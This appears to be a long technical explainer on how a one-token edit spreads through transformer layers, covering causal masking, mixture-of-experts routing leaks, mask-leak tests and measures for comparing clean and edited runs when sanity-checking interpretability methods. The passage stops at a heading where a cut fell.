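# How a change to one input token spreads through a transformer, and how that spread is used to check interpretability methods

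## Background: transformer states, single-token edits and sanity checks

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, or token. Almost all current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. Most are decoder-only, which means that a token can influence the computation for itself and later tokens, but not earlier ones. At each layer, the network computes a long vector of numbers for each token. Interpretability is the study of what these vectors encode and how they produce the output.

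Much interpretability research relies on a simple experiment. A researcher changes one token in a prompt, runs the model again and compares the vectors from the two runs. The architecture alone determines which vectors the change can affect, and the comparison shows which ones it did affect and how strongly. If an interpretability method's output conflicts with either of these facts, the method has gone wrong somewhere, even if the output looks plausible.

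### From text to next-token scores

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A prompt of n tokens has positions 1 to n. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, each embedding has 768 entries (*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, 2024).

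The model also needs information about word order. Some models add a second vector that depends only on the token's position, as in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). Others account for position later, when they compute attention, as in the equations of *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

The vector at each position then passes through L layers. The Llama 3.1 models from Meta have 32 layers in the smallest version and 126 in the largest. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each sublayer adds its output to the vector already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Write $h_j^{\ell}$ for its value at position j after layer ℓ, $E[t_j]$ for the embedding of token $t_j$, and $p_j$ for the position vector (zero in models that do without one).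 With N for normalisation and r as the index of an attention head, the whole computation is:

$$h_j^{0} = E[t_j] + p_j$$

$$g_j^{\ell} = h_j^{\ell-1} + \sum_{r} W_O^{\ell,r} \sum_{m \le j} a_{jm}^{\ell,r}\, v_m^{\ell,r}$$

$$h_j^{\ell} = g_j^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(N(g_j^{\ell})\big)$$

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, N(h_n^{L})$$

The second line is attention, and $g_j^{\ell}$ is the state halfway through the layer. Each head multiplies the normalised state at every position by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of the query at position j with the key at position m, divided by the square root of the vectors' length, gives a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

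$$a_{jm} = \frac{\exp\big(q_j \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)}{\sum_{s \le j} \exp\big(q_j \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)}$$

For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head adds up the values using these weights, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Both sums stop at position j. This restriction, called the causal mask, leaves every state before an edited token unchanged (prefix invariance).

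The MLP multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this separately at each position, so attention is the only sublayer that moves information between positions.

Normalisation rescales a vector before each sublayer uses it. LayerNorm, the older form, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Analysts often drop normalisation from the equations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does so on the grounds that, for a fixed input, it amounts to a linear map with a scaling factor, most of which neighbouring weights can absorb. The equations above keep N because the scaling factor will generally differ between two prompts.

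At the last position, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final state into logits, one score for each entry in the vocabulary. A softmax over the logits gives the next-token probabilities. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, adding the same constant to every logit does not change these probabilities. Many experiments therefore measure the difference between two logits rather than either logit alone.

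Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 vary these components but still add each one's output to the residual stream. In Llama 3, groups of attention heads share keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP with a set of "experts", only some of which process a given token.

### One prompt pair and its two runs

The running example comes from Barbero and colleagues, who used it to perturb Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. Their prompt is an encyclopedia-style passage on Shakespeare of just over 100 words. Its second sentence includes "He is widely regarded as the greatest writer in the English language". The second version of the passage replaces "greatest" with "best" and is otherwise identical.

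Call the pass on the original passage the clean run and the pass on the altered one the edited run. The edit position i is the place of the changed token. If $\tilde h$ denotes states in the edited run, the difference vector at position j and layer ℓ is

$$\Delta_j^{\ell} = \tilde h_j^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}.$$

A 150-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 150 × 33 = 4,950 of these vectors, counting the embeddings as layer 0. At layer 0, only the vector at the edit position is nonzero. It equals the embedding of "best" minus the embedding of "greatest", since the position vector cancels.

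Each sublayer adds its output to the state, so the difference at position j at any higher layer equals $\Delta_j^0$ plus the changes in all attention and MLP outputs at that position up to that layer. For "writer", the word just after the edited token, $\Delta_j^0$ is zero, so the whole difference comes from changes in sublayer outputs. The first output to change must be an attention output, because until then the MLP at that position receives the same inputs in both runs.

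Subtraction only makes sense if position j holds the same token in both runs, except at the edited position. Barbero and colleagues therefore chose a replacement that keeps the number of tokens constant. If "greatest" had been one token and its substitute two, every later word would have moved along by one position, and $\Delta_j^{\ell}$ would have compared "writer" with a different token. Tokenizers differ between model families, so a pair that lines up in one model may not line up in another. Anyone reusing the example should compare the two lists of tokens before comparing any states.

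### Replacing, nudging and overwriting

Swapping one token for another is the most natural edit, because both prompts are ordinary text that the model could receive in use. It is also coarse, because the vocabulary is finite and an experimenter cannot make the initial difference smaller than the distance between two token embeddings. Barbero and colleagues chose "greatest" and "best", which are close in meaning, to keep the perturbation small, but words with similar meanings do not necessarily have embeddings that are close together.

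A finer edit keeps the token but perturbs its embedding, replacing $h_i^0$ with $h_i^0 + \varepsilon u$ for some direction $u$ and small number $\varepsilon$. The perturbed vector usually isn't the embedding of any token. For small $\varepsilon$, the change in a later state $h_j^{\ell}$ equals $\varepsilon J_{ji}^{\ell} u$ to first order, where $J_{ji}^{\ell} = \partial h_j^{\ell} / \partial h_i^{0}$ is the Jacobian.

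The two kinds of edit can give very different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score input features, gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so someone who looked only at the slope would conclude that this input hardly mattered. This difference matters for the word swap that Barbero and colleagues offer as a way to estimate how the Jacobian behaves. The swap is reasonable as a rough guide, but its accuracy depends on how much the model curves between the two embeddings, which the swap alone doesn't measure.

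The remaining option is to leave the input unchanged and overwrite an internal state partway through the run. The new value can come from a run on another prompt, an average over many prompts, random noise or a vector of zeros. This edit changes only the computation after the chosen layer ℓ, whereas the other two start at layer 0. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can push the model into states unlike any it produces naturally, which undermines conclusions about what a component normally does.

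Unlike the other two edits, overwriting can also move information from a later position to an earlier one. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) copied the state at the last token of a prompt into an earlier position of the same prompt. The earlier position then held information about text that came after it, even though the causal mask was intact. Where an edit can have an effect depends on the position and layer of the overwritten state, regardless of where its new contents came from.

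### The methods under test

Six families of interpretability method come up repeatedly.

- An attention map displays the weights $a_{jm}$ of one or more heads, usually on the assumption that a large weight means position m matters to position j.
- A gradient attribution scores each input token by how strongly the output responds to a small nudge of its embedding, in some versions after averaging the gradient along a path between two inputs.
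- Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another and measures how far the output moves.
- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as part of speech, from an internal state, while a lens converts the state into scores over the model's own vocabulary.
- A learned feature dictionary, most often a sparse autoencoder, rewrites a state as a combination of a few directions drawn from a list of thousands, and people or other models then attach labels to those directions.
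- A verbal description is text that a language model generates about an internal state after someone has inserted that state into its computation.

Patchscopes, the technique Hussein and colleagues present, belongs to the last family. In one demonstration, they took the state at the token "Wales" in a prompt naming Diana, Princess of Wales, and substituted it for a dummy token's state in a second prompt that asked for descriptions of people and places. The model then generated a description. They repeated this with the state from each of the model's 40 layers.

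These methods produce different kinds of results, so they have to be tested differently. Attention maps and gradient attributions assign numbers to positions, and activation patching measures how a state affects the model's output. The other methods describe one state at a time. A researcher can test these descriptions by applying the method to the same position and layer in the clean run and the edited run. A deterministic method should give the same description if the two states are identical, but its descriptions may or may not differ if the states do.

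### What a sanity check can settle

A sanity check tests a condition that any sound method of a given kind must meet. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) explains the logic through invariances. Every explanation method ignores some changes to the model or the data. If a method ignores a change that the task requires it to register, the user can reject it for that task. The paper's tests, on image classifiers, randomized a network's weights or its training labels. One popular method highlighted nearly the same "important" pixels after the weights were randomized.

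A single-token edit provides an even simpler check. Many attribution methods explain how a model's output on one input differs from its output on a reference input, or baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several rules for these methods. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that is the same in both inputs. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score when exactly one feature differs and the output changes. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the full change in output.

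Suppose the input is the "best" passage, the baseline is the "greatest" passage and the output is one next-token logit. The passages differ in only one token, so a method that satisfies missingness and completeness must attribute the entire change in the logit to that token and nothing to the others. A method that gives "Shakespeare" a nonzero attribution violates at least one of these properties, and we can check this without a theory of what the model has learned about Shakespeare.

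The rejection applies only to methods that claim to explain a difference. A plain gradient map has no baseline. It measures how the output would respond to a small change at each position, so it will normally, and correctly, give nonzero scores to tokens throughout the passage. A sound method can also fail the check because of a bug or a misaligned pair of prompts. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) guard against bugs in *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, by running its code on hand-built models.

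Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. A short program could run the model on both passages, subtract the logits and assign the difference to whichever token differs. It would meet all three rules perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model computes the logits from the input.

Failing a lenient check can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 50% chance of being sound, and that the check passes all sound methods and 90% of unsound ones. Failing lowers the chance that the method is sound to zero, while passing raises it only to about 53%. If the check passed only 10% of unsound methods, passing would raise the chance to about 91%. Many checks in current use are closer to the lenient case, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the phrase "a low bar" even for ruling out findings that would also appear in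 a network with random weights.

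## Which positions and layers an edit can reach

Replacing "greatest" with "best" cannot change the state of any earlier word, at any layer, in any model that follows the equations above. The causal mask guarantees this for any weights, trained or random. The states of later words can change, but whether they do, and by how much, depends on the weights and the text.

### Why earlier states stay the same

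We prove prefix invariance one layer at a time, from the bottom of the network up. Let i be the edit position and j any position before it.

At layer 0, the state at position j is $E[t_j] + p_j$. Both runs have the same token at this position, so their states there match.

Suppose that all states before position i match after layer ℓ−1. The query at j depends only on the state at j, and j can attend only to keys and values from positions m ≤ j, all before i. The scores, attention weights and weighted sums are therefore the same in both runs, and so is the halfway state $g_j^{\ell}$. The MLP at position j takes only this state as input, so $h_j^{\ell}$ matches too. Since the states before i match at layer 0, they match at every layer.

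This argument holds however large the edit is and however many tokens change from position i onwards. Rewriting the whole passage after "He is widely regarded as the" would leave the states of those six words unchanged. But the argument assumes that positions mix only in attention. If a model normalised each vector by an average over the whole prompt, for example, a late token could rescale every earlier state. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic, and on real hardware rounding can leave small differences at positions before the edit.

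The same fact has a compact form in terms of the Jacobian. Stack the states of all n positions into one long vector. The Jacobian from layer 0 to layer ℓ then becomes an n × n grid of blocks, in which $J_{jm}^{\ell}$ gives the response at position j to a small nudge at position m. Prefix invariance makes every block with m > j zero. For three positions:

$$J^{\ell} = \begin{pmatrix} J_{11}^{\ell} & 0 & 0 \\ J_{21}^{\ell} & J_{22}^{\ell} & 0 \\ J_{31}^{\ell} & J_{32}^{\ell} & J_{33}^{\ell} \end{pmatrix}$$

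Each layer's Jacobian is block lower triangular, meaning that all blocks above the diagonal are zero. Block column i describes how a small change at position i affects the output at each position. The product of two block lower triangular matrices is also block lower triangular, so the blocks above the diagonal stay zero however many layers are added.

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* that if the diagonal blocks, which describe how each position responds to its own earlier state, are invertible in every layer, then the whole Jacobian is invertible. Any tiny change to the prompt's states at one depth then corresponds to exactly one tiny change at an earlier depth. So a tiny change to one token's embedding must, to first order, change the state at that token's position in every layer. The result doesn't strictly cover a word swap, because that change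 is not tiny.

### How far an edit can travel

With full attention, one layer is enough for an edit at position i to reach every later position j. The softmax gives every visible position a positive weight, so the attention output at j includes some of the value at i. The edit also changes the key at i, which shifts the attention weights at j.

The mask only determines where states can differ, so a later state may still stay the same. This can happen if the value and key matrices both map the difference at i to zero, or if the changes cancel.

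Some models save computation with a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to itself and the w−1 tokens before it. One layer can carry a difference at most w−1 positions to the right, and ℓ layers at most ℓ(w−1). Suppose "greatest" is token 20 of a 150-token prompt and the window is 16 tokens. The last position is 130 tokens away and each layer covers at most 15, so the edit cannot affect the state there before layer 9. If a model mixes windowed and full layers, the limit holds only up to the first full layer.

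### A toy model with uniform attention

A model small enough to work out by hand illustrates these rules. Each state is a single number, and each layer adds to it the mean of the states at its own position and all earlier ones. This corresponds to attention that weights these positions equally, with no MLP or normalisation.

The model is linear, so the differences follow the same rule as the states and don't depend on the original values. If there are four positions and the input at position 2 rises by 1, the differences begin as (0, 1, 0, 0). Position 2 averages over two positions, so the first layer adds 1/2 to its difference. The same layer adds 1/3 at position 3 and 1/4 at position 4.

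| After layer | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Position 1 stays at zero, and one layer carries the difference to every position to the right of the edit. The second layer adds more than the first because positions 3 and 4 also receive differences that reached their neighbours in the first layer. At position 4, for instance, the new value is 0.25 + (1.5 + 0.33 + 0.25)/4, or about 0.77.

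With a window of two tokens, each position averages only its own state and its left neighbour's. The differences are (0, 1.5, 0.5, 0) after one layer and (0, 2.25, 1.5, 0.25) after two. Position 4, two steps from the edit, first differs after layer 2, as the formula predicts.

The even weights are the least realistic part of the model. In trained heads, the weights depend on content, and a head that put most of its weight on an attention sink at position 1 would pass on much less of the edit.

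### What can still affect the prediction

At the top of the network, the logits at the last position depend only on $h_n^L$. No other position can influence them after the last attention sublayer, because the final MLP, the normalisation and the unembedding matrix all work on one position at a time.

Ding and colleagues state this as a result about interventions. If someone adds a vector to the prompt's states after the last layer and leaves the stored keys and values unchanged, only the addition at the final prompt token can affect the answer's logits, and only for the first answer token. The restriction to the first answer token holds only if the answer tokens are fixed in advance. If the model generates freely, the edit can change the first token, which then joins the context and can affect the logits for later tokens.

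If the edit is at token 20 of the 150-token prompt, in a 32-layer model with full attention, the two restrictions mean that 757 of the 4,950 difference vectors must be zero: 627 at positions before the edit and 130 at layer 0 after it. The other 4,193 can be nonzero. Of these, 130 are at layer 32 in positions before the last, where even a large difference can no longer affect the next-token prediction.

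Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, express this second restriction as a proposition about "causal support". They fix a target position t and measure how sensitive its prediction is to the state at position s after layer ℓ:

$$\kappa_{\ell,s} = \big\lVert F^{1/2} H_{\ell,s} \big\rVert_F^2, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

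Here $H_{\ell,s}$ is the Jacobian of the target's mean-centered logits with respect to that state, and p is the vector of next-token probabilities. The matrix F gives more weight to logit changes that alter those probabilities. The proposition is that H and κ are both exactly zero if no chain of connections through the remaining layers leads from s to t.

In a model with full attention, this rules out little. Every position up to t has such a chain until the last layer, so the only zeros are the future positions and, after the final layer, every position except t. With a sliding window the same reasoning excludes many more states. The proof also gives a formula for the states that do have a chain. The Jacobian from one state to a later one is a sum over all paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its layer-by-layer responses:

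$$\frac{\partial h_t^{L}}{\partial h_s^{\ell}} = \sum_{\text{paths } s \to t} \;\; \prod_{\text{steps } u \to r} G^{(r \leftarrow u)}$$

In the toy model, the difference can travel from position 2 to position 4 in two layers by three paths. It can stay at position 2 in the first layer and move to position 4 in the second, which contributes 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. It can move to position 3 and then to position 4, which contributes 0.33 × 0.25 = 0.083. Or it can move to position 4 in the first layer and stay there, which contributes 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.313. These contributions add up to the 0.77 in the table.

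Real models have too many paths to list, with more than 10³³ across 32 layers between tokens 20 and 150 of the example. Mudarisov and colleagues used the formula to get an upper bound on κ by summing the sizes of all the path products. This bound ignores cancellation between paths, so it can be far above the true value. The researchers also estimated the actual scores and used them to choose which token updates to delete from compressed models. Deleting the lowest-scoring updates raised prediction error much less than deleting updates at random, and about as much as deleting by attention score.

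A heatmap of derivatives can show which states affect a given state and which states it affects. Take the state at position 10 after layer 5 of GPT-2 small as an example. Its derivatives with respect to lower-layer states can be nonzero only at position 10 or earlier. The derivatives of higher-layer states with respect to it can be nonzero only at position 10 or later. Each cell of the heatmap holds a single number, and the choice of number determines which changes are visible. For example, the derivative of a state's length misses any change that affects only the vector's direction.

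### Other masks and stored states

Bidirectional encoders such as BERT, which classify text or fill in gaps rather than continue it, have no causal mask. An edit anywhere in the text can therefore reach every state above layer 0. In a bidirectional version of the toy model, each layer would add the mean of all four states, and the edit at position 2 would give (0.25, 1.25, 0.25, 0.25) after one layer.

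A prefix-style mask combines the two designs. Tokens in an opening block, such as an instruction or an image, can all attend to one another, and attention is causal after the block. An edit inside the block can change every state in it, including those to the left of the edit. Prefix invariance, where an edit leaves everything before it unchanged, should therefore hold only for edits after the block.

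Training pipelines often pack several short documents into one sequence to avoid wasting space. Under a plain causal mask, an edit in the first document can change the states in every later document. A document mask prevents this by letting each token attend only within its own document. An experimenter who packs several test prompts into one sequence needs such a mask, or the second prompt's "clean" states will depend on the first prompt.

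During generation, a model stores the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed instead of recomputing them for each new token. This works because of prefix invariance, which means that new tokens cannot change the states at earlier positions. After an edit at position i, the stored entries before i remain correct, but those at every later position are out of date in all layers above the first, even where the token is the same. A program that recomputed only the edited token's entries would make the edit seem to spread less than it does.

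Overwriting a state after layer ℓ has a similar limit. Ding and colleagues point out that the stored keys and values in layers 1 to ℓ stay the same, so the edit can affect later tokens only through the layers above ℓ.

### When tokens compete for experts

Mixture-of-experts models can break prefix invariance even with a correct causal mask. These models replace the MLP with a set of experts, and a router scores how well each token suits each expert. In the most common design, token choice, each token goes to its highest-scoring experts. This choice depends only on the token's own representation, as *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) notes, so the proof above still works.

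An edit can change the state at an earlier position when tokens compete for places in an expert, as they may have to when engineers try to share the work evenly. The clearest case is expert choice, in which each expert picks the tokens with the highest scores. If an expert has two places and the scores of four tokens are 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, it takes tokens 1 and 3. If an edit to token 4 then raises its score to 0.7, the expert takes tokens 1 and 4 instead. Token 3 loses its place, so the state at position 3 changes.

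Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information about the future such assignments could carry. If each token uses K of N experts on average and R = K/N, they show that one layer can leak more than

$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token. With 16 experts and an average of two per token, that comes to 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Their vocabulary had 32,000 entries, so about 15 bits would identify the next token. The calculation shows what the assignments have room for, and a trained model may use much less of it. Their own balancing method, which they developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek, adjusts the router using the load from earlier batches, so later tokens in the current text have no influence.

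Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, ran into the same difficulty with a model in which only the top-scoring tokens pass through some layers and the rest skip them. Whether a token is among the top scorers depends on later tokens, which don't exist yet during generation. The researchers trained the model to predict from each token's own state whether it would be selected, and reached 99% accuracy. With the same weights, the model can therefore break prefix invariance when it selects tokens from the whole sequence and preserve it when it generates text using these predictions.

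Under token choice, tokens can also compete for places if each expert has a limited number. In *GShard* (2020), an early large-scale design, a token whose chosen experts are both full gets no expert output, and its residual stream passes through unchanged. What an edit can reach then depends on which tokens get places. Raposo and colleagues note that many implementations favour tokens that come earlier in the sequence or the batch. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an alternative that ranks tokens by router score, and *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) also ranks candidates before allocating places. With ranking, a later token with a high score can displace an earlier one.

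Other prompts in the batch can also change a prompt's states. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) observes that when a group contains tokens from different sequences, those tokens compete for places in the experts, and the model is deterministic only for the batch as a whole. The same prompt can therefore produce different states when it is batched with different prompts. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an attack that uses other tokens in the batch to keep a target prompt's tokens from their preferred experts. The attack caused an error when each expert had room for 20% or 40% of the batch's tokens, but not for half or more.

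| How tokens get places | Can a later token in the prompt alter an earlier state? | Can another prompt in the group alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token choice, no limit on places | No | No |
| Token choice, limited places, earliest first | No, with one expert per token | Yes |
| Token choice, limited places, highest score first | Yes | Yes |
| Expert choice within one sequence | Yes | No |
| Expert choice across a batch | Yes | Yes |
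| Fixed score threshold, no limit on places | No | No |

The second row has a qualification because the router may pick two experts for a token. If the program places every token's first choice before any token's second choice, a late token's first choice can take the place that an early token's second choice would have filled.

The last row describes the method in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each expert keeps a running estimate of the score a token needs and accepts any token that scores above it, so tokens no longer compete. The experiments also capped the number of tokens per expert to avoid running out of memory, and tokens compete again whenever more of them qualify than such a cap allows.

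Sun and colleagues also tested what happens when models trained with expert choice lose access to the other tokens. When experts chose from pools of about 2,000 tokens, the loss rose from 2.874 in training to 2.910 in evaluation with fixed thresholds. With pools of 512,000 tokens, it rose from 2.840 to 2.843. They attribute the larger gap to noise, since a small pool gives a poor estimate of the general threshold. A model that had learned to use leaked information would also show a gap, so these figures can't distinguish between the two causes.

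Some designs don't make tokens compete for places in an expert, but they still mix positions. In the Soft MoE layers that Puigcerver and colleagues built for image models, each expert processes weighted averages of all the tokens in a sequence, so every token can affect every other one, though other inputs in the batch have no effect. *Lory* (2024) blends its experts into a single network for each segment of text. In training, it chooses each blend from the previous segment to avoid leaking information from later tokens to earlier ones. At inference, it chooses one blend per layer from the average state of the whole prompt. If that blend also processes the prompt, an edit to the last word can change the states at the first.

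Clean and edited prompts in the same batch may even compete with each other for places. Running each prompt separately, or raising the limit until no token loses a place, removes this source of difference.

### Testing for a leaking mask

A mistake in the mask rarely causes a crash. More often, the model has access to the token it is supposed to predict, so the training loss looks surprisingly good but the generated text is poor. Programmers therefore test the mask directly, with gradients or edits.

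The gradient test starts by switching off dropout and any other random component. It then multiplies the entries of the final state at a position j by random numbers, adds up the results, and computes the gradient of that sum with respect to every input embedding. The gradient must be zero at all positions after j. It should also be nonzero at j and at earlier positions that can affect j, because zeros everywhere would mean the test had not measured any influence.

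The random numbers prevent that failure. The next-token probabilities always add up to 1, so their plain sum has a zero gradient even if the mask is missing. The entries of LayerNorm's output, before any learned rescaling, always add up to 0, which causes the same problem.

The edit test runs two prompts that differ only at position i and compares the states before i at every layer, allowing for rounding. The pattern of any differences helps locate the bug. If the mask is missing, all earlier positions can change in the first layer. If it is off by one, so that each token can also attend to the next, the difference moves one position to the left per layer, reaching i−1 after the first layer and i−2 after the second. A useful variant runs the first i−1 tokens alone and then as part of the full prompt. Their states should match in both runs.

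The two tests detect different errors. The gradient test covers all later positions at once and doesn't depend on which words are chosen for an edit, but it can completely miss a leak through expert choice. In the earlier example, a small change to token 4 would leave that token's score well below 0.6, so the expert would pick the same tokens and the gradient at position 3 would be zero. Only an edit large enough to change the ranking reveals the leak, so testing a mixture-of-experts model requires many different edits. It also requires comparing the same prompt run alone and in a full batch, under the routing rule that the experiment will use.

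## Measuring the difference and separating it from rounding error

A difference vector $\Delta_j^{\ell}$ can have thousands of entries, so researchers must reduce each vector to a single number before comparing positions or layers. They use several measures for this, and a difference can grow by one measure while shrinking by another. Rounding error affects all of these measures and can make the clean and edited runs differ at positions that the edit cannot reach.

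### Length, relative difference and angle

The most direct measure is the Euclidean length $\lVert \Delta_j^{\ell} \rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It gives the distance between the two states, but not whether that distance is large for states of that size. This matters because states usually get longer with depth. The relative difference divides by the length of the clean state:

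$$r_j^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_j^{\ell} \rVert}{\lVert h_j^{\ell} \rVert}$$

The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this example with invented numbers for one position:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference vector | 2 | 6 |
| Length of the clean state | 10 | 60 |
| Relative difference | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The absolute difference triples while the relative difference halves, because the sublayers between the two layers widen the gap between the runs but lengthen the state by a larger factor. The relative difference is usually the better guide to how the next sublayer will respond, because normalisation rescales each state before the sublayer uses it. The absolute difference is better for checking whether the layers in between added to the gap.

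Neither measure separates a change of length from a change of direction. If an edit made a state 1.5 times as long without turning it, the relative difference would be 0.5, but RMSNorm would remove almost all of the change before the next sublayer. Cosine similarity measures direction alone:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{h \cdot \tilde h}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert \tilde h \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two states point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It ignores length, which matters in later layers because the same attention output changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one.

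Cosine similarity also responds weakly to small changes. For two states of equal length with relative difference $r$, it is exactly $1 - r^2/2$, so a 10% difference gives 0.995 and a 1% difference gives 0.99995. A table that rounds cosines to three decimals would show the second pair as identical.

A few entries can dominate all three measures. *LastOPD* (2026) reports the average absolute size of each entry, or channel, in the hidden states of five models, and in each model the largest was 32 to 83 times the median. Suppose a state has 4,096 entries, one equal to 83 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. The large entry accounts for 63% of the squared length. If an edit left that entry unchanged and randomized the signs of all the others, the cosine between the original and edited states would still be about 0.63. A simple precaution is to recompute each measure without the largest channels.

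### Comparing a whole layer at once

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives one score for a whole layer. Put the clean states at n positions into the rows of a matrix X and the edited states into the rows of Y, then subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula is easier to understand in another form. For each run, make an n × n table of the dot products between the centred states at every pair of positions. CKA is the cosine between the two tables.

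The tables record only how positions relate to one another, so rotating every state in the same way leaves CKA at 1. Multiplying every state by the same constant also leaves it at 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a measure for comparing representations within and across networks should ignore both changes. This makes sense for two separately trained networks, whose individual neurons need not correspond, but it is a drawback for two runs of the same network, because the next layer's weights act on particular directions. An edit that rotated every state in the same way could change everything the next layer computes without lowering CKA. Subtracting the column means also hides any vector that the edit adds equally at every position.

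CKA, like the cosine between two states, barely changes when differences are small. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) derives the size of the change for CKA computed from tables of distances rather than dot products. A random residual with standard deviation σ lowers CKA by about $\sigma^2 / 2\varsigma^2$, where ς is the overall spread of the distances, so a residual one tenth the size of that spread would lower the score by only about 0.005. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) also finds CKA insensitive to moderate differences. Orthogonal Procrustes, an alternative that did well on most of that paper's tests, rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Two runs of the same model already share their axes, so a researcher can skip the rotation and measure the distance directly.

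Another problem is that short prompts inflate the standard CKA score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that this score tends towards 1, even for unrelated random matrices, as the number of features grows relative to the number of samples. A 150-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B gives 150 samples of 4,096 features. A debiased version of CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1, corrects the inflation.

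A single position can also change the score greatly. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which moving one state in one of two identical sets lowered CKA almost to zero. A single-token edit can lead to the opposite error. States before the edited position are the same in both runs, so if one of them is far longer than the rest, it dominates both tables and pushes CKA towards 1 whatever happens at later positions.

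### Comparing predictions

The measures above apply to internal states. To compare outputs, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean next-token probabilities p and the edited ones $\tilde p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \tilde p) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{\tilde p(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. With the clean run first, it gives most weight to tokens that were likely in that run. A paper needs to state which run comes first because KL divergence isn't symmetric. With two possible tokens and natural logarithms, a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) gives 0.23, while the reverse change gives 0.31.

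KL divergence can be very small even when the model's most likely token changes. In the example above, the most likely token stays the same. If the probabilities of two leading tokens move from (0.501, 0.499) to (0.499, 0.501), the divergence is only 0.000008, but a model that always picks the most likely token now writes a different one, and the two continuations may have little in common.

Any output measure also misses changes that don't affect the prediction at the position where it is taken. An edit could alter thousands of states and leave the next-token probabilities almost unchanged because the changes cancel out or matter only for later tokens.

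### Matching tokens before subtracting

All these comparisons of states need prompts that line up token by token. If each word is one token and "greatest" is token 20, replacing it with "most celebrated" shifts everything after it:

| Position | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | the | greatest | writer | in | the |
| Edited prompt | the | most | celebrated | writer | in |

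The differences from position 21 onwards will be large, but most of their size comes from comparing different words.

Comparing "writer" at position 21 with "writer" at position 22 is better, and *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) does something similar on a larger scale, comparing the states of the same user query after different system prompts (instructions placed before the query). But moving a token also changes its position information. In a model that adds a position vector to each embedding, the two "writer" states already differ at layer 0. In a model that uses relative distances, "writer" and the words after it stay the same distance from one another but move one step further from everything before the edit. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the new words and the shift.

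Small spelling changes can cause the same problem. A typo may split a common word that had its own token into three or four tokens. Changing only the last letter can change how the tokenizer splits the whole word, so the first token that differs may begin before the changed letter. Someone who located the edit by letter rather than by token could then mistake this for a violation of prefix invariance.

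### Six ways of damaging a text

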